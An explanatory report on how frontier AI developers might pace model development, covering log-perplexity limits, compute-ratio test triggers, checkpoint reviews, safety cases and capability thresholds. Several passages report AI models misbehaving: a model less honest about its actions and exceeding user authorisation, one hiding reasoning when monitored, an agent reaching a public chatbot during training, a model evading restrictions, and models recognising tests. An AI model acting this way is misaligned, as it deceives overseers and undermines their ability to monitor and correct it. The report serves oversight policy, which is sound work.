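Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits based partly on log-perplexity. Mint's *Explained* quotes four caveats from his essay, including that developers use different test texts and training data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A lower number on one company's curve than on another's does not mean a better model unless both companies used the same test. Microsoft's AI chief also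 objects that the scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

Pachocki also warns that log-perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, and that it leaves out progress after pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, makes a model much more capable without lowering its log-perplexity. Kaplan calls the measure an excellent research tool but likewise says that it leaves out progress from reinforcement learning.

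Pachocki's last caveat is that nobody knows how low log-perplexity can go. It cannot reach zero, because some of any text is unpredictable. For example, a programmer may choose between two equally good names for a variable, and no model can reliably predict which. As models approach the minimum, Pachocki expects smaller reductions in log-perplexity to mean larger leaps in intelligence.

Suppose the floor is 0.60. The drop from 0.91 to 0.80 then removes 35% of the avoidable error, and the drop from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38%, although it is only about half as large. If the floor is 0.30, the same two drops remove 18% and 13%. So even if people agreed to measure steps by the share of avoidable error removed, they could not say which of these two steps was larger without knowing the floor. A limit of 0.05 per step might be cautious now but reckless near the floor, where the same drop removes a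 larger share of the avoidable error.

The shape of OpenAI's curve could also be a measurement artefact, as Toby Ord suspects. In accepting this possibility, thezvi notes that OpenAI admits to using a small amount of test data. The data come from the company's own code. Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki concedes this code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

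Changes in tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, could also distort the curve. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the curve corrects for this. If a new tokenizer divides the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to predict. A model as good as GPT-4 would then score 0.96 instead of 0.91. An uncorrected change of that size could hide more than two years of progress at the old rate. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens would avoid the problem.

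A developer could also raise the score on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be extremely capable without using the letter Z. If one token in 200 contained that letter, and the model gave each one a probability of one in ten trillion, its log-perplexity would rise by about 0.15. A model with a true score of 0.70 would then appear well above 0.80. An inspector might notice a trick this crude, but subtler ones are possible. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on log-perplexity would be good, but not as good as other ways of pacing development.

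### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

On Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's chart, log-perplexity hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. The ECI score rose 28 points, from 125.8 to 153.8, which is more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. By the rule of thumb of five points per doubling, that increase corresponds to an 80% time horizon nearly fifty times as long.

Both measurements could be right, since log-perplexity leaves out post-training. But OpenAI would have needed at least 14 steps to get from one model to the other under a limit of two ECI points, while it could have made the change in one step under a limit based only on log-perplexity.

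Two models can even rank in opposite orders on the two scales. Mowshowitz also reads the chart as showing GPT-4.5, a very large model without reasoning training, at about the same level as the much later GPT-5.5, which would put it ahead of GPT-5.2 in log-perplexity. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4.5 is well behind even GPT-5. Replacing GPT-4.5 with GPT-5.2 would therefore be a step backwards in log-perplexity but a large step forwards on their scale.

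### Whether equal numbers can mean equal capability

In August 2026, the researcher Gregory Lewis argued that no existing measure can settle how large a step is. Comparing steps requires an interval scale, where a difference of one unit means the same amount everywhere. On the Celsius scale, for example, the rise from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the rise from 20 to 30. Scores on a mathematics exam usually don't have this property. A student who gets six questions right is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but we can't conclude that she is 50% better.

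Lewis argues that a test score may be an uneven measure of the skill it tests, and that the skill may be an uneven measure of what people want to know. Scores often still put models in the right order, because a model with a higher score is probably better. But the gap between two scores shows how much better one model is only if both relationships are very close to exact. Chess ratings come nearest to meeting this condition, because being good at chess is almost the same as winning games.

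Distances on the ECI, which looks like an interval scale, depend on the S-shaped curve that its designers chose. The curve makes an improvement from 27% to 50% count as much as one from 73% to 88%. Other curves can fit the scores about as well and give different distances. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, because the broad trend would look similar. He worries more that people design new benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the tests change along with the models. If progress slows while each new benchmark separates models over a narrower range of ability, the index can show the slowdown only under the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow a curve of the same shape. Without that assumption, the data give little more than a ranking of the models.

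The measured size of a step depends heavily on the choice of scale. For example, METR's 50% time horizon rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6. Measured in hours, that step was larger than all previous AI progress combined, but on a logarithmic scale it was only a little more than one doubling among many. Lewis thinks the steep curve of time horizons and the nearly straight line of the ECI show the same progress on different axes, and that neither shows its true shape. He makes a similar objection to log-perplexity, which he compares to reaction time in people, because it is related to intelligence but equal changes in it don't correspond to equal changes in intelligence.

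This is a strong objection to any rule that treats two points as a fixed amount of risk, but a weaker one to step limits in general, because a limit can be useful even if steps can't be measured exactly.

### What a limit can do without a true scale

Some rules only require knowing which of two models is more capable, without knowing by how much. For example, a developer could promise to study every model that scores higher than the last one it studied, on any of several measures, before building a better one. The weakness of this rule is that it allows a jump of any size and only ensures that a study follows.

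Small differences in score are also easier to interpret than large ones. If capability rises smoothly with a score, then over a short enough stretch of the scale, half the increase in score means about half the increase in capability. People who don't know how much capability a point represents can still make the next step smaller than the last by allowing fewer points. This fails over long stretches of the scale, where the value of a point may change, and wherever an ability appears suddenly, as one might between 0.70 and 0.68 in log-perplexity.

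Using several measures together catches some steps that a single measure would miss. A rule might, with purely illustrative figures, limit each step to two ECI points and a change of 0.01 in log-perplexity. The ECI limit would have caught the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and the log-perplexity limit would catch a large improvement in pretraining before anyone had run the benchmarks. A developer would also have to game both measures to evade the rule. But a limit smaller than the measurement error is not useful. With a small test set, a change of 0.01 might be noise, and developers would then stop for steps that had not happened or miss real ones.

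Engineers could also measure directly whether their knowledge of the old model still holds for the new one. Before testing the new model, they could write down what their study of the old one leads them to expect, such as how often it will cheat on impossible tasks or which safeguards it will get past. If the old model cheated 10% of the time and the new one cheats 40% of the time, the step was large in the sense that matters for safety, regardless of the change in ECI. This method gives no warning before training, and it works only for behaviour that engineers think to test and that the model does not hide. Developers could also pass by making vague predictions, so someone else would need to check that the predictions were specific enough to be proved wrong.

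## Fixed ratios between training runs and safety tests

Between September 2023 and May 2024, three developers adopted rules that require them to repeat safety tests whenever a model's effective compute has grown by a set factor since the last round. The tests are for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models "after every 4x jump in effective compute", even in the middle of a training run. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* set a factor of two in December 2023, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set a factor of six in May 2024.

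| Developer | Growth in effective compute that triggers tests | Other trigger | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4x | Every three months | "will conduct" |
| OpenAI | More than 2x | A "major algorithmic breakthrough" | "would include" |
| Google DeepMind | 6x | Every three months of fine-tuning | "are aiming to" |

The second trigger exists because a model can improve after pretraining, through fine-tuning or better software tools. OpenAI set no fixed period for these tests, but promised to run them as often as necessary to catch any non-trivial change in capability. It did not define "major breakthrough".

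Google DeepMind estimates that six times the effective compute corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. The model grows less than the compute because engineers usually enlarge the training data along with it. If both grow by the same factor, that factor is the square root of six, or about 2.4.

### The tests in one training run

Suppose a developer's last tested model took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and the next will use the same methods but take 23 times as many, or 4.6 × 10²⁶. If the new run uses compute at a steady rate for 100 days, the three rules require tests on the days below. The last column uses Redwood Research's very uncertain estimate that skill rises by about one standard deviation with each tenfold increase in effective compute.

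| Rule | Days with tests | Number of tests | Largest gain in skill between tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 9, 17, 35, 70 and 100 | 5 | 0.3 standard deviations |
| 4x | 17, 70 and 100 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 6x | 26 and 100 | 2 | 0.8 |

These numbers include a test of the finished model, which has not grown by the full factor since the previous test. A developer that tested only after each full multiple would test four times, twice or once.

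The tests come close together at the start of the run and far apart at the end, because each one happens only after the total has grown by a fixed multiple. Under the 6x rule, the developer would train for the last 74 days without testing.

The real schedule would be more complicated. If the new run also used training methods that were twice as efficient, it would have 46 times the effective compute of the old one. That would add one test under each of the 2x and 6x rules and none under the 4x rule. Anthropic also warned that, partway through training, a model's performance may not rise in proportion to compute, and that an unfinished model may look weak because its fine-tuning is incomplete.

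These rules limit how far a model can improve without a test, but none of them limits the size of the whole run, so the finished model can still be a very large step from the one before it. Under the 4x rule, a developer could train a model with a thousand times the effective compute of its last one, as long as it tested five times and found nothing dangerous.

### How early a test has to give a warning

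If a test detects an ability only once it is dangerous, the model may already be well past that point, so the test has to give a warning at a lower level of ability. Anthropic called the distance between the two levels a safety buffer and aimed for a factor of six. A model would set off the warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous.

The buffer has to be at least as large as the interval between tests. In the worst case, a model has slightly less than a sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute at one test and just avoids setting off the warning. By the next test it has four times as much, or about two-thirds of the dangerous level. That test sets off the warning, and effective compute can grow by another 50% before the model becomes dangerous. With a buffer of *b* and an interval of *r*, this margin is a factor of *b*/*r*.

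Anthropic wanted the margin so that it could continue training while it ran the tests. In the 100-day example, a 50% increase takes about nine days after the test on day 17 and 35 days after the test on day 70. If the tests outlast that period, the developer has to stop training or risk passing the dangerous level before it has the results. Anthropic expected serious tests to be slow, since they would probably require fine-tuning the model first.

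Google DeepMind's buffer was at least as large as the interval between its tests. It planned tests that it was confident a model would trigger before coming within a factor of six in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical level. A buffer of exactly six would leave no margin, because a model that narrowly avoided the warning at one test could be at the critical level by the next. A model could also gain a factor of five in effective compute and eleven weeks of fine-tuning without being due for a new test, and together these might take it further than the buffer allows.

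OpenAI relied on forecasts, with a monthly report from the team responsible for the tests, rather than setting a buffer as a multiple of compute. In one of its example scenarios, the team discovers a much more effective way to prompt models and then predicts that a new model will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months, when its training ends. OpenAI halts the model's development until it has enough safeguards.

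A buffer or a forecast works only if engineers can predict how an ability will grow, so neither would help with an ability that appears suddenly. To set a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which an ability becomes dangerous, engineers need to know what a model with six times the compute will be able to do before they build it.

Anthropic also set out what it would do after a warning. If the safeguards for the next level were ready, it would apply them and continue training. If not, it would pause and investigate whether the warning was a false alarm. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic would lock down the model's weights at once, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

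### Limiting the size of the run

A stricter rule would limit how much effective compute could increase from one finished model to the next. For example, a developer might be allowed at most four times the effective compute of the last model it had finished and studied. To increase effective compute by a factor of 23, it would have to build two models in between. Engineers could then study complete models in ordinary use, rather than copies of an unfinished one.

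Training the intermediate models would take extra compute. With three equal steps, each model would need about 2.8 times the compute of the one before, and the two intermediate runs would together use a little under half as much as the final run. In a long series where every model has *r* times the compute of its predecessor, all the earlier runs together use about 1/(*r* − 1) as much as the latest. That is a fifth at 6x, a third at 4x and the same amount at 2x. Developers could reduce the extra compute by continuing to train an intermediate model instead of starting again.

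A limit on how fast training compute may grow each year would miss a large source of growth if it covered only raw compute. In an example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a year of progress brings three times as much computation and methods that are three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. If a law then froze raw compute, effective compute would still triple every year, and a 23-fold increase in it would take 34 months instead of 17.

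### Reinforcement learning and time to think

Anthropic's original policy suggested measuring effective compute by log-perplexity, which leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning. This became a bigger problem with OpenAI's o1 models, which learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, according to the *o1 System Card*. Redwood Research compared o1-preview, o1 and o3 on competitive programming and a mathematics contest, and found that each model was about one standard deviation better than the one before. OpenAI said o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Redwood Research thinks the increase in reinforcement learning from o1-preview to o1 was probably similar.

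A developer can increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold without adding much to total compute if the starting amount is small. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes one. Increasing reinforcement learning to 10 units raises the total from 101 to 110, and a further increase to 100 units raises it to 200. If each tenfold increase adds one standard deviation of skill, the model has gained two standard deviations while its total compute has not quite doubled. Even the 2x rule, if applied to raw compute, would not have required a test.

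A measure of effective compute based on what models can do would reflect the change. Redwood Research estimates that two standard deviations are equivalent to a hundredfold increase in effective compute. But the developer would then have to test the model's capabilities to decide whether a capability test was due. This can work if the developer uses a quick, automatic test to decide when to run a slow, thorough one, although the quick test must be good enough to detect dangerous improvements.

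Letting a finished model think for longer uses no training compute, so no ratio between training runs can account for it. The three-month limits could, but they are the same whether a developer spends that time making a few minor adjustments to a model or transforming it with a huge amount of reinforcement learning.

### What became of the ratios

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the factor of four but put a quick test before the full assessment. A model needed the full assessment if it had at least four times the effective compute of the last model to receive one, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for these improvements because it had no better way to measure their effect. Because the policy compared each model with the last one fully assessed, rather than with its immediate predecessor,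 small updates could not add up to a large increase in effective compute without a full assessment.

The first version had set the time limit at three months. Anthropic explains in its record of changes that this schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and over improving their methods. Anthropic also dropped the sixfold buffer, because the science of testing was not mature enough for anyone to know how large a buffer should be. Instead, it required informal estimates of how further training and research would affect a model's results.

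Anthropic did not fully keep to the original rules. It acknowledged in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, which announced the second version, that it had completed one set of tests three days late and that standard techniques might have brought out slightly better performance in some tests. The delay matters little on its own. Weak testing is more serious because it makes a model look further from danger than it is, which uses up part of the buffer unnoticed.

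The changelog lists no changes to the schedule in 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped its pledge to pause. The July 2026 version has no compute trigger. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, but does not quantify that phrase. If it determines that a model used only internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

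Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite by saying that it had often been unable to tell whether a model had passed a capability threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place alone. It had also supported a long laboratory trial to learn more about biological risks, but found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Anthropic did not discuss the factor of four in its explanation.

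The other two ratios did not last long either. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 dropped the 2x trigger and covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold. Google DeepMind aimed to put its first framework, which contained the 6x rule, into practice by early 2025, but *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* dates the second version to February 2025. The second version promised regular tests without giving a ratio, so the 6x rule may never have governed a complete training run.

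### Ratios compared with calendar time

At recent rates of progress, scheduling tests by ratio rather than by date may make little difference. Redwood Research estimates that effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. At that rate it doubles in three months, quadruples in six and grows sixfold in eight, so Anthropic's reports come about as often as tests would under the 2x or 4x rule.

The two kinds of schedule diverge if progress speeds up. Redwood Research's median guess is that effective compute would grow a millionfold in the first year after AI systems fully automate AI research, if developers went as fast as they could. The table shows what steady growth at different rates would mean.

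| Growth in effective compute per year | Time between tests under the 4x rule | Growth between tests six months apart |
|---|---|---|
| 15x | 6 months | 4x |
| 225x (twice as fast on a logarithmic scale) | 3 months | 15x |
| 1,000,000x | 5 weeks | 1,000x |

With a fixed six-month schedule, the untested step would grow from a factor of four to a factor of a thousand without breaking the rule. A fixed ratio would keep the step the same size, but the company would have to run thorough tests every five weeks, when it had already found three months too short. It would have to stop training until each round of tests was finished, or rely on AI systems to test faster.

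## Reviewing checkpoints while a model is being trained

A checkpoint review divides a long training run into steps, with a decision after each one. The ratio rules specified when a developer had to test an unfinished model but gave less detail on how. A half-trained network is hard to test without preparation, and the original may improve while engineers prepare and test a copy.

### How a review works

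A review has five stages:

1. Engineers save a checkpoint.
2. They give a copy of it enough post-training to follow instructions and use software tools.
3. They test the copy for dangerous abilities and for misbehaviour such as deception.
4. They compare the results with those of the last checkpoint they reviewed.
5. Someone with authority over the run decides whether to continue it, change it (for example, by removing tasks that teach the model to cheat) or stop it.

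The comparison has to cover behaviour as well as ability. OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that the newer model was less honest about what it had done and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. OpenAI cancelled its release. Judging by the version number, the step between the models was small, but behaviour still got worse.

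The table gives rough costs for one review of the pretraining run in the earlier example, which trains a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. The costs are based on a 100-day run and illustrative amounts of post-training and testing.

| Stage | Work | Share of the run's computation |
|---|---|---|
| Saving | 200 gigabytes of weights, or over a terabyte with the records needed to resume training | Almost none |
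| Post-training | 10 billion tokens | 0.1% |
| Testing | 100 tests of a billion tokens each | 0.3% |
| Waiting for results | All the training chips idle for a week | 7% |

On these figures, waiting costs far more than testing. Post-training could also become expensive if each checkpoint received all the reinforcement learning planned for the finished model, so reviewers have to use a shortened version of it.

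During pretraining, the developer can avoid the wait by continuing the run while staff test the copy. If testing a checkpoint from day 50 takes a week, the run will have used 14% more computation by the end of the test. This is small compared with the twofold to sixfold increases that the ratio rules allowed. The model also takes no actions during that week, because in pretraining it only predicts text.

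During reinforcement learning, a model takes actions, often with software tools, and can do harm before anyone has finished testing it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that got access to a public chatbot during a training task. Developers therefore have to monitor the training run in addition to testing saved copies of the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computation being monitored.

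### Why a raw checkpoint looks weak

A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining continues text instead of following instructions. If asked to break into a test network, it might write more requests of the same kind. It may therefore score zero even if it has much of the necessary knowledge.

Engineers also usually gradually shrink the adjustments to the weights towards the end of pretraining, which noticeably improves the model's predictions. A checkpoint from the middle of the run lacks this improvement. To estimate what the finished model could do, engineers can train a copy of the checkpoint a little further with shrinking adjustments while the main run continues as planned.

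Safety training can hide abilities too, because a model that refuses to help with an attack will fail a test of whether it can carry one out. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* summarises the company's first framework, under which OpenAI would fine-tune models for dangerous capabilities before testing them, and would test versions with and without safeguards.

In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi points out that no team can draw out a model's full abilities the way internet users will after release. He concludes that developers should set their thresholds low enough to allow for what the tests missed. The allowance has to be larger for a checkpoint because its training, like the testing, is incomplete.

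### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK's AI Security Institute tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack called The Last Ones. The model has to take over a small corporate network, which the institute estimates would require 20 hours of work from a human expert. The network has no active defenders, and the model can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

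In April 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model had finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished it. In May, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint had finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier checkpoint had failed to finish.

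The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often as the older one, though both had the same name. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, matching the older checkpoint, so on this test the newer checkpoint led its predecessor by as much as it led a rival company's model. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also gave the newer checkpoint to its partners. A rule that applied only to newly named models would not have covered it.

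But ten attempts are too few to establish how large the step was. The results are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65% for the earlier checkpoint and from 26% to 88% for the later one. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about 37% of cases where nine of the twenty attempts succeeded. The institute would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%.

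Other evidence makes a real improvement more likely. The later checkpoint also did better on Cooling Tower, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes an early internal version of Mythos Preview and a "much stronger" version from April. Testers could also learn more from each attempt by comparing the number of steps completed, since a success rate counts a failure at step 31 the same as a failure at step 2.

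The extra attempts would take a developer little computation. In the example above, 84 attempts of 100 million tokens each would use about 0.03% of the computation in the pretraining run. They would take longer if the developer had only a few copies of the simulation, but it could run many copies at once.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A regulator who asks for a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who is expected to show that the system is safe.

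OpenAI's initial guidelines cover three kinds of safeguard, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes:

- **Alignment:** Developers should check that their training tasks don't reward cheating, and should measure how often the model recognises that it is in a test. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model that earns rewards for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to hide what it is doing.
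- **Containment:** Developers should use checkpoints from the run to attack the sandbox, the closed environment where the model trains, and repair any weaknesses they find.
- **Monitoring:** A live system should look for misaligned actions, alert staff and automatically pause the run before the model does harm. Developers should keep records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.

A copy of a checkpoint is useful for testing the sandbox because it has nearly the same abilities as the model that the sandbox must hold. The test requires a safety analysis first, since the developer is deliberately asking a capable model to break out.

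The guidelines also call for written dissents and the ability to return to an earlier checkpoint. According to thezvi, they name the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist as the people who approve a run. He would also give the board and technical staff a veto, so that the decision isn't left to one level of management.

All three approvers work for the company that wants to train the model. The Next Web reports that OpenAI has merged its safety and research teams under one vice-president, so the head of safety may answer to someone who is also responsible for research progress. In November, OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access to checkpoints and other internal material. They will begin with safeguards and alignment during training and internal use. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI describing this work as "complementing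 our safety cases".

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, is more doubtful. Safety engineers normally draw a boundary around a system and argue that it is safe under stated conditions, but Long thinks that applying this method to advanced AI quickly runs into unsolved scientific problems. For example, a safety case for a training run might depend on the model having no internet access. If the model escapes its sandbox, the safety case no longer applies.

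### Checks before staff use the model

A review can stop a model during training or at a later stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sandboxes, practical use by employees, and release. A model needs a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI relies mostly on containment during research, and more on alignment as the model gets wider access.

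Internal use can reveal problems that tests have missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees with limited access to a new long-running model saw it get around restrictions in ways that earlier tests had not predicted. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests and improved both the model and its monitoring. When it replayed some of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity, so it restored limited access.

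This is how small steps are supposed to work, though the first users were exposed to an inadequately tested model. Staff at other companies may have less protection. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes two AI researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, as saying that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

Outside testers sometimes see early versions too. OpenAI gave more than 100 testers snapshots of GPT-4o from different stages of training over several months before its release, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

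The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI provides for lighter tests, such as automated ones, between full assessments. Developers run them at trigger points they define in advance, for example by training computation, time or stage of development. These tests resemble the quick test that Anthropic once used to decide whether a model needed a full assessment. But because developers choose their own trigger points, two companies can follow the Code and still allow very different increases in capability between tests.

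EU rules also apply to changes after release. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says that OpenAI must revise its safety report on a model if post-training changes the model's capabilities. A change like the one between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints could therefore require a revised report even if the model's name stayed the same.

### Models that recognise the test

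A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass a checkpoint review. OpenAI's guidelines address this with blocking thresholds, which stop a run if the model recognises tests too often. Checkpoints help because engineers can measure how often each one recognises tests. If the rate jumps from 5% to 40% between two reviews while the model's behaviour seems to improve, they have good reason to distrust the improvement.

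Reviewers can measure how often a model recognises a test only when they can detect that recognition. A model might still notice that it is being tested but stop mentioning it. Tests based on real incidents are harder to recognise, but they cover only the kinds of failure that have already happened.

### Abilities that appear between checkpoints

An ability may also develop entirely between two reviews. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* gives the example of in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt without changing the weights. It emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computation. Testing at every doubling of computation would have placed at least two tests within that period, and testing at every fourfold increase would have placed at least one. With tests at every sixfold increase, the whole change could have happened between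 two of them.

Saving a copy of the model takes few resources, so engineers can save one every day and test only a few. If a review finds an ability that was absent 30 days earlier, they can test the copy from the middle of that period, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Five rounds of tests are enough to find the day the ability appeared, provided it did not disappear again in between. Knowing the day may help them find the cause, but the model already has the ability by the time a review detects it. They would need more frequent reviews to catch it earlier, or safeguards strong enough to contain a model somewhat more capable than the last test showed.

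### The cost of stopping

By the last review of a long training run, the developer has spent most of the money and needs only a little more to finish. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he believes the company moves from launch to launch too quickly to take enough care. Under pressure to finish and launch, people may respond to a worrying result by testing again until they get a better one.

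Checkpoints make it cheaper to stop a training run. If a developer reviews a run at ten evenly spaced points and has to return to the last good copy, it loses at most a tenth of the training. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra but hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, so its pretraining may keep its full value. In August, it also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it studied smaller ones, which shows that a developer can refuse to continue before spending the money.

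Returning to an earlier checkpoint helps only if the problem began after that checkpoint. If a model learned to deceive from its pretraining data, another round of reinforcement learning might suppress the behaviour in tests without removing it. The developer would then have to discard the base model as well, and the review procedure does not reduce the cost of replacing it. The developer could at least make it harder to lower the standard once that cost is known by deciding in advance which results would require discarding the base model, and by giving someone outside the research team the power to enforce the decision.

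## Capability thresholds and waiting periods between generations

In November 2026, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed conditions that every leading developer would have to meet before moving to a more capable model. One proposal would set a series of capability thresholds, and a developer could pass each one only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. The other would require a waiting period during which a developer could not use a new model to help build the next one.

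A waiting period ends on a known date, whether or not anyone has learned anything about the model, while a developer stopped by a capability threshold must wait until the safeguards are ready, which could take a week or ten years.

### Pachocki's common limits

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI better. He wants the industry to agree on a first limit and on what developers must achieve before crossing it. According to The Free Press Journal, he eventually wants a framework for successive limits based on log-perplexity (a model's average error in predicting held-out text) and other measurements.

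The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) quotes Pachocki's example of such an achievement, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and a monitor is a program that checks it for signs of misbehaviour. Monitoring works only if the model writes down what it is really doing. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

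Pachocki thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could begin as soon as 2027. He points to mathematics, where OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year. After the company switched to a better model, answers to long-standing questions arrived one after another in a single Slack thread. If AI research followed the same pattern, models could improve much faster than the methods for monitoring them.

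Developers can more easily stay within a limit on log-perplexity than a limit on an ability such as hacking. Engineers can track log-perplexity throughout pretraining and predict its final value fairly well from smaller runs, so they can plan a run that stops short of the limit. They can't plan this way for hacking ability, which they discover only by testing a checkpoint or the finished model.

If the first limit were 0.70, a developer at 0.76 would reach it in about five months if its score fell as fast as OpenAI's has since early 2026. If a better monitor took a year to invent, the developer would then have to stop improving its pretraining for seven months. It could still make its models more capable through reinforcement learning, so the limits need other measurements too. The limit would also allow the developer to go from 0.76 to 0.70 in a single step.

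Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect, as Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes. The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer agreeing to the plan.

### OpenAI's statement of 30 November

Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made similar thresholds company policy in *People must remain in control of the future*. They also called for a limit on how capable AI becomes relative to people. OpenAI's reason is that a system far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control, even if it is perfectly aligned.

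Altman and Brockman want the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. This fits the argument for small steps, since people can repair a failure only if they notice it. But they also say that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. If that continues, each threshold will be harder to pass than the last, and developers may have to choose between a more capable model and one they can monitor.

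A limit relative to people is difficult to express in log-perplexity, the measure that OpenAI favours, because even fairly old language models predict the next token better than people do. Altman and Brockman would let the limit rise as human capabilities grow, and a scientist with a better AI assistant can do more than before. If they count people together with their AI tools, each new model could help justify a more capable successor.

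Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obey it, or what would happen to those that did not. They acknowledge that interpreting the standards will take some judgement.

### Amodei's thresholds

Amodei had published his own proposals a few hours earlier. According to the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI, the last of his five principles for legislation also uses capability thresholds, but a qualified public agency would set them. The law would block the training or deployment of models that pass the thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

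| | OpenAI | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Log-perplexity and other evaluations | Capability, with no particular metric |
| Who sets the thresholds | Developers, by agreement | A qualified agency |
| Condition for passing | Sufficient safeguards, beginning with monitorability | Safety improvements that match the gain in capability |
| Enforcement | Not specified | Regulators could block training, internal use or release |
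| Value of the first threshold | None | None |

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. Inspectors can check a cap more easily, but a cap allows more capable models every year as training methods improve. A threshold keeps the limit on capability fixed, but applying it requires measuring capability, which raises all the problems of scale described earlier.

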